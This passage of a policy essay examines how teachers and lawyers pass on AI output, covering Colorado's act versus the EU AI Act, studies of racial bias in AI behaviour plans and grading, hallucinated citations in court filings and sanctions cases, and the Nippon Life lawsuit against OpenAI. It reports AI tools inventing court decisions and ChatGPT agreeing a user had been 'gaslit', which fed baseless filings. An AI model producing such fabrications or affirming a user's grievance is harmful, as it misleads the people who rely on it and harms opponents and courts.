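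The act also lets schools use procedures they already have under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal student records law of 1974. FERPA lets parents inspect a child's education records and ask the school to amend anything inaccurate or misleading. If the school refuses, the parents can have a hearing. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college.

Reusing FERPA's procedures means schools don't need a second set. The procedures suit the absence error well but are a poor way to challenge a judgment. Under FERPA, parents can argue that the school recorded a mark wrongly, but not that the pupil deserved a better one, and Colorado's act does not require scores or opinions to be corrected either. The act does require a school relying on its existing procedures to offer "reconsideration where applicable". The attorney general's final rules should make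 clear that this means reconsidering the decision itself, because a hearing about the record alone would not give the boy the review that a rejected job applicant gets.

| Use of AI | EU AI Act | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking pupils for limited places | High-risk, with notice and explanation | Covered, through the school's own procedures |
| Marking an ordinary essay | High-risk, with notice but probably no explanation | Probably not covered |
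| Detecting cheating in an exam | High-risk, with an explanation if the result is serious | Covered if it costs the pupil a place or similar opportunity |
| Writing a behaviour plan | Probably not high-risk | Probably excluded |
| Simplifying worksheets | Usually not high-risk | Excluded |
| Inferring emotions from faces | Banned, with narrow exceptions | Not banned |

Neither law gives the boy much protection against a bad behaviour plan, even though researchers have found signs of bias in plans of this kind.

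### The same pupil under different names

In August 2025 Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children's use of technology, published an assessment of four AI assistants for teachers: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category a "moderate risk" (Common Sense Media, 2025). Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the test that got the most attention. Researchers asked Gemini and MagicSchool for a plan for a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the prompt 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with white children and 50 times with names they associate with Black children, split evenly between boys' and girls' names.

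For "Annie", Gemini emphasised "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression. For "Lakeesha", it recommended "immediate" responses. For "Kareem", it advised the teacher to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, and did not mention positive reinforcement.

In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, says the plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" individually. The differences appeared only when the researchers compared the two full sets, and a teacher with a few plans a year cannot make that comparison.

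Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the findings. Chalkbeat's account gives examples of the wording but not how often it appeared, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it is hard to judge how large the difference was. Google still switched off the shortcut that offered teachers these plans while it did more testing.

MagicSchool tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, which is sensible but solves only part of the problem. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models for feedback on 600 essays by eighth-graders, changing only the description of the pupil who wrote each essay. Names alone had small and inconsistent effects on the feedback, while stating the pupil's race, disability or language status had larger ones.

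Teachers often have a good reason to include details about a pupil in a prompt, such as that the pupil is still learning English. In one study, when the prompt included that detail, the feedback used words such as "spelling" and "verb" more and words such as "evidence" and "reasoning" less. The 20 words most typical of this feedback rose from 4.9 per cent of the words counted to about 8.7 per cent. A pupil with a good argument and weak spelling might therefore hear mainly about the spelling. The study used older models, the newest being GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and did not measure what pupils learned.

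### Marks that depend on the marker

AI can mark as consistently as people in some settings. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested 171 configurations on a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. The best was off by 1.64 points out of 35 on average, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. The other configurations did worse, and the choice of prompt affected the results. Training five small models on about 3,900 graded examples nearly removed their sensitivity to instructions to mark harshly.

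Children's short answers seem to be harder for language models to mark. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, combined 890 results from earlier studies and found that language models did worse than human markers. Some of the questions that people found easiest to mark were among the hardest for the models. A teacher who checks the tool's work could therefore miss its mistakes, because she will naturally look hardest at the answers she would have found difficult herself.

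Hardy also gave ChatGPT a third-grader's story twice, changing only the word "White" to "Black" in the description of the child. The score fell from one out of two to zero. One pair of outputs is not enough to distinguish racial bias from chance, especially since Hardy shows that adding a space or two to a prompt can produce a very different document. But even if chance explains the drop, marks that vary with such trivial changes are unfair to pupils of any race.

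The severity of the marking also depends on the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that two models could match human markers' rankings of essays equally well and still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Upgrading a model to a new version shifted scores by as much as 13 per cent of the scale. In the worst case, a pupil whose essays earned 70 out of 100 in October could get 57 for equally good work in March, with such an upgrade in between, and the teacher might conclude that the pupil had stopped trying.

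A school can guard against this by keeping 30 to 100 essays marked by people and comparing the tool's scores with the human scores. Colorado's act requires developers to tell their customers about material updates only if they sold the system for consequential decisions, which do not include ordinary marking.

### Lessons with nothing to correct

The best evidence that a tool can affect pupils who never use it concerns lesson preparation. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a randomised experiment run in spring 2025 in a chain of private schools in Turkey. It involved 193 teachers and, according to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, 2,816 pupils in 14 schools. Some teachers received an assistant based on GPT-4o, which they used for ten weeks, mostly for lecture notes, assignments and exams. The others taught as usual.

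Pupils whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 46th percentile. Average exam results did not change, but both results and confidence fell among pupils of the weaker teachers.

*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports two limits of the study. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials, so they cannot explain the result. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools. Sungu suspects that strong teachers treat the AI output as a first draft, while weak ones use it unchanged.

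The study measured a loss that could occur even if no worksheet contained a mistake. Human review is meant to catch errors, so a dull but accurate worksheet would pass. On average, teachers did not change their minds about whether AI helps pupils learn.

### The teacher under the four-part test

The teacher knows things that no developer does, such as that the boy hits people when he has to read aloud, and she can reject a behaviour plan that ignores this. On condition (a), though, she usually knows little about the tool. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers from early 2026. Only 18 per cent had received formal guidance on AI, and 58 per cent had received no guidance on using it for grading and feedback. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, reports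 that half of schools have no policy.

Teachers use AI mainly to save time. In a survey by the Walton Family Foundation (2025) and Gallup, teachers who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. Among those who used it at least monthly, 37 per cent prepared lessons and 16 per cent graded with it. Use seems to have levelled off since, according to *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026). Teachers do not necessarily spend the saved time checking the AI's output. TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports a YouGov survey in which 35 per cent of teachers worked fewer hours, while 55 per cent worked the same hours but spent the saved time on other tasks.

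Condition (b) is therefore doubtful for marking. A teacher with 150 pupils who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 25 hours. If she lets the tool mark them and checks each result for two minutes, she needs five hours, but two minutes is barely enough to read a two-page essay once. Teachers also vary in skill, and Torney warns that new teachers may rely on tools that give struggling readers easier texts by default. Each simplified text looks helpful, but a pupil who reads only simplified texts for a year will not catch up.

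Condition (c) looks better. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) describes classrooms where pupils questioned the AI's scores, especially when kind comments came with a low mark, and teachers stepped in and kept the final say. Those pupils could object because they had seen the feedback and knew it came from an AI. The evidence on editing is thinner. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reports a grading pilot in which 13 of 19 teachers answered a survey. Most of them had made minor changes to the AI's marking criteria, and none had made major ones. The criteria may have been good, or the teachers may have accepted them too readily.

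Condition (d) is the weakest. A teacher cares about her pupils and may hold a licence, but she answers mainly to the school. American courts have generally refused to hear claims for bad teaching since *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), in which a young man said he had finished high school reading at a fifth-grade level. A patient can sue a nurse for a careless dose, but a pupil could not realistically sue over a year of bad worksheets. A pupil with a recognised disability is in a better position, because federal special education law gives his parents a place on the team that writes his plan and a right to challenge it, though they may not know that AI drafted it.

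### A notice for every worksheet

Teachers and school leaders can fairly object that duties like these would add paperwork and protect nobody. If each of the boy's six teachers used AI for one worksheet a day, his parents would receive 1,080 notices in a 180-day school year. They would soon stop reading them, and the teachers would lose some of the hours the tools save. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59 per cent of American educators used AI last year, and that 64 per cent of those users said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Some of that time presumably goes to pupils.

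The objection holds for worksheets. Even in the Turkish schools, a notice would have given parents nothing to act on, but the schools could have compared results across classes and helped weaker teachers use the assistant better.

The argument is much less convincing for marks that count towards a place or a qualification, and for plans that stay in a child's file. There are few of these, each concerns a named child, and a parent can often spot what is wrong with them. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises teachers not to use AI at all for behaviour plans, special education plans or progress reports, because the tools work from limited information. A milder rule would let the teacher use the tool but require her to record that she did and show the parents the plan before it takes effect.

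Parents would not detect a racial pattern either, since they see only their own child's plan. Developers can test for one by changing the name in a prompt and running it a hundred times, as Common Sense Media did, and school districts can repeat the test before they buy. If either finds a pattern, the developer can fix it for every school at once, without asking teachers to do more.

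## Paralegals, lawyers and the people affected by legal work

Opposing lawyers look for mistakes in court filings, and judges read the filings too, whereas parents rarely see enough of a teacher's AI-drafted plans to spot a pattern of mistakes. As a result, courts have an unusually public record of professionals passing on false AI output. The record covers only court filings, though, and much legal work is never filed.

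### From the paralegal's prompt to the judge

Suppose a woman breaks her hip in a fall at a supermarket in Texas and hires a small law firm. The supermarket asks the judge to dismiss her case, and a paralegal at the firm has an AI tool draft the reply. The draft cites eight court decisions, two of which do not exist. The lawyer skims it, signs it and files it. The supermarket's lawyers, who charge $400 an hour, spend six hours looking for the two decisions, and the judge's clerk looks for them too.

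The paralegal is the direct user and the lawyer is a professional intermediary. The client is an affected person, because she may lose the case if the brief is bad. The supermarket is also affected, because it paid $2,400 for a search that could find nothing.

Suppose the paralegal had instead asked the tool how long the client had to sue, and it had answered three years. That is the usual limit for such claims in New York, but Texas allows two. If the lawyer believes the answer and sues after thirty months, the client will probably lose her whole claim. The supermarket will point out the missed deadline, but it has no reason to ask whether an AI caused it. So this mistake, though more harmful, is less likely to appear in any record of AI errors.

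The lawyer at first does well on the four-part test. Any lawyer can look up a decision or a deadline in minutes, so condition (b) is easy to meet. Condition (c) also seems to be met, because nothing goes to court without a signature. Condition (a) is less certain, since the lawyer may not know that the paralegal used AI.

### The lawyer's duties

Each American state has its own rules of professional conduct for lawyers, mostly based on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary professional body. Rule 1.1 requires competence, including the thoroughness that the work reasonably needs. Rule 3.3, on candour, forbids lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or fail to correct one they made earlier. A lawyer who files an invented decision without checking it usually has not lied, but breaks Rule 3.3 if they learn of the mistake and don't correct it.

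Rule 5.3 covers paralegals and other staff who are not lawyers. The version in Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* has three parts:

- Partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep staff conduct in line with lawyers' duties.
- A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to the same end.
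- A lawyer answers for an assistant's misconduct only after ordering it, knowingly approving it, or, as a manager or supervisor, learning of it in time to limit the damage and failing to act.

If the paralegal used a chatbot in secret, the lawyer would probably not be in breach of the third part, but a firm that had never told its staff anything about AI could still be in breach of the first.

ABA Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI, though state courts and regulators need not follow it. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes the opinion's requirement that managers "must establish clear policies" on AI, and notes that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task. Under the opinion, a lawyer must answer truthfully if a client asks about AI use, and must raise the subject unprompted if the output will influence a significant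 decision in the case. The lawyer need not tell the woman with the broken hip that AI polished a letter, but should tell her before she accepts a settlement that AI estimated her chances. This rule avoids a notice on every document and bases disclosure on what matters to the client, whether or not she ever interacts with the system.

| Source of the duty | Who enforces it | What the client can get | What the opponent can get |
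|---|---|---|---|
| Rules 1.1, 3.3 and 5.3 | State disciplinary authorities | Usually no compensation, though a breach can support a malpractice claim | Usually nothing |
| Court rules on signed filings | The judge, often at the opponent's request | Sometimes a refund of fees | Often the legal costs of dealing with the filing |
| Malpractice law | The client, by suing | Compensation for what the mistake cost | Normally nothing |

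Malpractice law matters most to the client, but it is hard to use. To win a malpractice claim, the woman who missed the deadline must prove that she would have won her original case against the supermarket. Most states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, so even a successful claim may go unpaid. Condition (d) therefore holds for the client, but less firmly than you might expect from the lawyer being licensed. It does not hold for the supermarket, which normally cannot sue the other side's lawyer for carelessness and must ask the judge to order that lawyer to pay.

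### False citations in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically a citation. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it held 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

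The recent figures may rise as he finds more decisions, but the improvement is probably real, because lawyers are using AI more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

On 12 October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in the database, of which 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives a similar split for June, when there were 1,058 American entries. The yearly number involving lawyers is still growing, from 207 in 2025 to 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

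Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But the count doesn't measure how often lawyers miss false citations, because nobody knows how many invented decisions have passed through the courts unnoticed. In the experiments on clinicians, researchers knew how many errors there were because they had planted them. Opponents also look only for errors that hurt them, so they are unlikely to point out that a brief leaves out its own client's best argument.

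Specialist legal tools still need checking. A 2025 article cited by the UNC Law Library found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Those tools have probably improved, but in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted relying on CoCounsel, a product sold to lawyers. A paralegal may reasonably trust such a tool more than a public chatbot and check it less.

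### Who paid for the mistakes

The chain in *Garner v. Kadince* (Utah Court of Appeals, 2025) closely resembles the one in the supermarket example. An unlicensed law clerk used ChatGPT to prepare a petition, and the lawyer Richard Bednar signed it without checking it. Neither he nor his colleague Douglas Durbano knew that the clerk was using AI, and the firm had no policy on it. The opposing party discovered that one of the cited decisions, *Royer v. Nelson*, did not exist outside ChatGPT.

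The court ordered Bednar to pay the opponents' legal fees for answering the petition and attending the hearing, and to give $1,000 to a legal charity. Both lawyers had to refund what their client had paid for the petition. The court relied on Bednar's signature, which certified that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law. It found no breach of the candour rule, even though Utah's version covers reckless statements as well as knowing ones.

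The client did much worse in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order* describes a June 2025 brief by Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, as "peppered with false citations". Feldman kept filing unchecked AI material despite the court's orders. In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a decision on whether it had infringed anything. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) presumes that Affable's remedy now is to sue Feldman for malpractice. In October, apparently in the same case, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

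American courts generally treat clients as bound by what their lawyers do, and the Supreme Court endorsed this principle in *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962). Otherwise, a party could escape the consequences of its lawyer's conduct while its opponent was harmed by the delay. But Affable had no obvious way of knowing that the citations were false. When a client took no part in the misconduct, a judge could first fine the lawyer and give the client time to hire another.

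Clients sometimes share the blame. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the court fined the lawyer $5,000 over hallucinated material. It also fined the lawyer and the client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* notes that the client had filed several motions himself.

A Delaware case from November 2026 tests condition (b). A judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated citations but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing a lawyer who took responsibility is fair, but the other side still faced false citations, however little time that lawyer had.

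Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that the lawyers had deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law that relied on them.

### When the person using the tool has no licence

Most paralegals in the United States are unlicensed, although Arizona and Utah license some to practise in limited areas. According to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, paralegals generally need not pass an ethics exam, certification is voluntary, and state bars cannot make them attend regular ethics training. Staff who are not lawyers "are not subject to professional discipline", according to the comment to Kansas's Rule 5.3. In the Utah case, the court's list of sanctions does not include the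 clerk.

A rule that relies on a licence therefore relies on the supervising lawyer. One example is the RISE Act's protection for developers whose tools a "learned professional" uses. It would probably not apply until the lawyer used the output. Relying on the lawyer works if the lawyer has time to supervise. A lawyer with two paralegals who each produce five documents a day can check each document for ten minutes and finish in under two hours. With twelve paralegals, the same checks would take ten hours. Rule 5.3 requires "reasonable efforts" but doesn't limit the number of staff, so a regulator would usually examine the workload only after something had gone wrong.

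People who pay for help outside a law firm lack even this protection. Charlotin summarises *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), in which a man representing himself hired an online consultant, purportedly a lawyer, to write his appeal cheaply. The consultant used generative AI, and the brief contained at least 22 invented citations. Although the man had not used the AI himself, he was responsible for what he filed, and the Missouri court dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 in damages.

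### The justice entry in the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists the administration of justice as a high-risk use. The entry covers systems meant for judicial authorities, or people acting on their behalf, to use in researching and interpreting facts and law and in applying the law to a particular case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The preamble excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments.

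A law firm's drafting tool normally falls outside the entry because the firm works for its client, even though it hopes to persuade the judge. If a partner also sits as an arbitrator and uses AI to weigh the parties' evidence, that use could be high-risk, since an arbitrator decides the dispute.

Suppose the supermarket case took place in France after December 2027, when these rules start to apply. If the judge's research tool missed a decision in the woman's favour and she lost, she should have been told about the tool and could ask for an explanation of its role. If her lawyer's tool missed the same decision, the AI Act would give her neither right. The distinction makes some sense because a judge's ruling binds people who did not choose the judge, while a client chooses her lawyer and can sue for negligence. France and Germany also require lawyers to carry liability insurance, which makes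 condition (d) worth more to the client there than in much of the United States.

Colorado's new act does not fill the equivalent gap in America. The 2024 act it replaced listed decisions about legal services as consequential, but the new act dropped them.

### A chatbot, no lawyer and an opponent

Lawyers also protect the other side, because they are not allowed to file baseless claims. A person who replaces a lawyer with a chatbot removes that safeguard. In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, alleging such a case.

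*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it because she had signed a release. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it answered that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings in two lawsuits. The filings included an invented citation and unsupported accusations against one of Nippon's lawyers.

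Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with its settlement contract, abusing the legal process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI asked the judge to end the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue people who misuse ChatGPT. The case was still pending on 9 October.

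The parties disagree about intent on the first two claims. OpenAI says that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the conversations from monitoring chats. Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself by also praising ChatGPT for helping people without lawyers, but a tool can be useful without intending anything. Nippon will need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew, and general monitoring of millions of chats may not be enough.

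Nippon's licensing claim raises the question of whom a duty protects. Kalish thinks that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken Illinois law. But Kalish also quotes an 1841 Illinois decision that explained the limits on who may represent a litigant as "for his protection against the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". On that reasoning, the law protects the person who receives the bad advice, which here would be Dela Torre rather than Nippon, her opponent. Nippon also relied on a statute written for unlicensed individuals and did not use a 1917 Illinois act that bars corporations from providing legal services.

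An ordinary product liability claim would avoid the question of intent. But Nippon's loss is purely financial, and Illinois courts generally do not allow product claims for such losses.

Without a claim against the developer, the opponent must rely on the judge to penalise the user. People who represent themselves must sign their filings, and federal courts hold them to the same basic duty of reasonable inquiry as lawyers, but judges often give them a warning. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States who had faced monetary sanctions by March 2026, the largest more than $66,000. Somebody living on disability benefits may be unable to pay even a fraction of that.

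If developers had to pay instead, they might withdraw their tools, as they might in medicine. Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer. A narrower duty to check that cited decisions exist would cost developers much less. The non-profit Free Law Project already offers free tools that check citations against court records. This check would have caught the invented citation in Dela Torre's filings, but it would not have stopped her from reopening a case she had settled.
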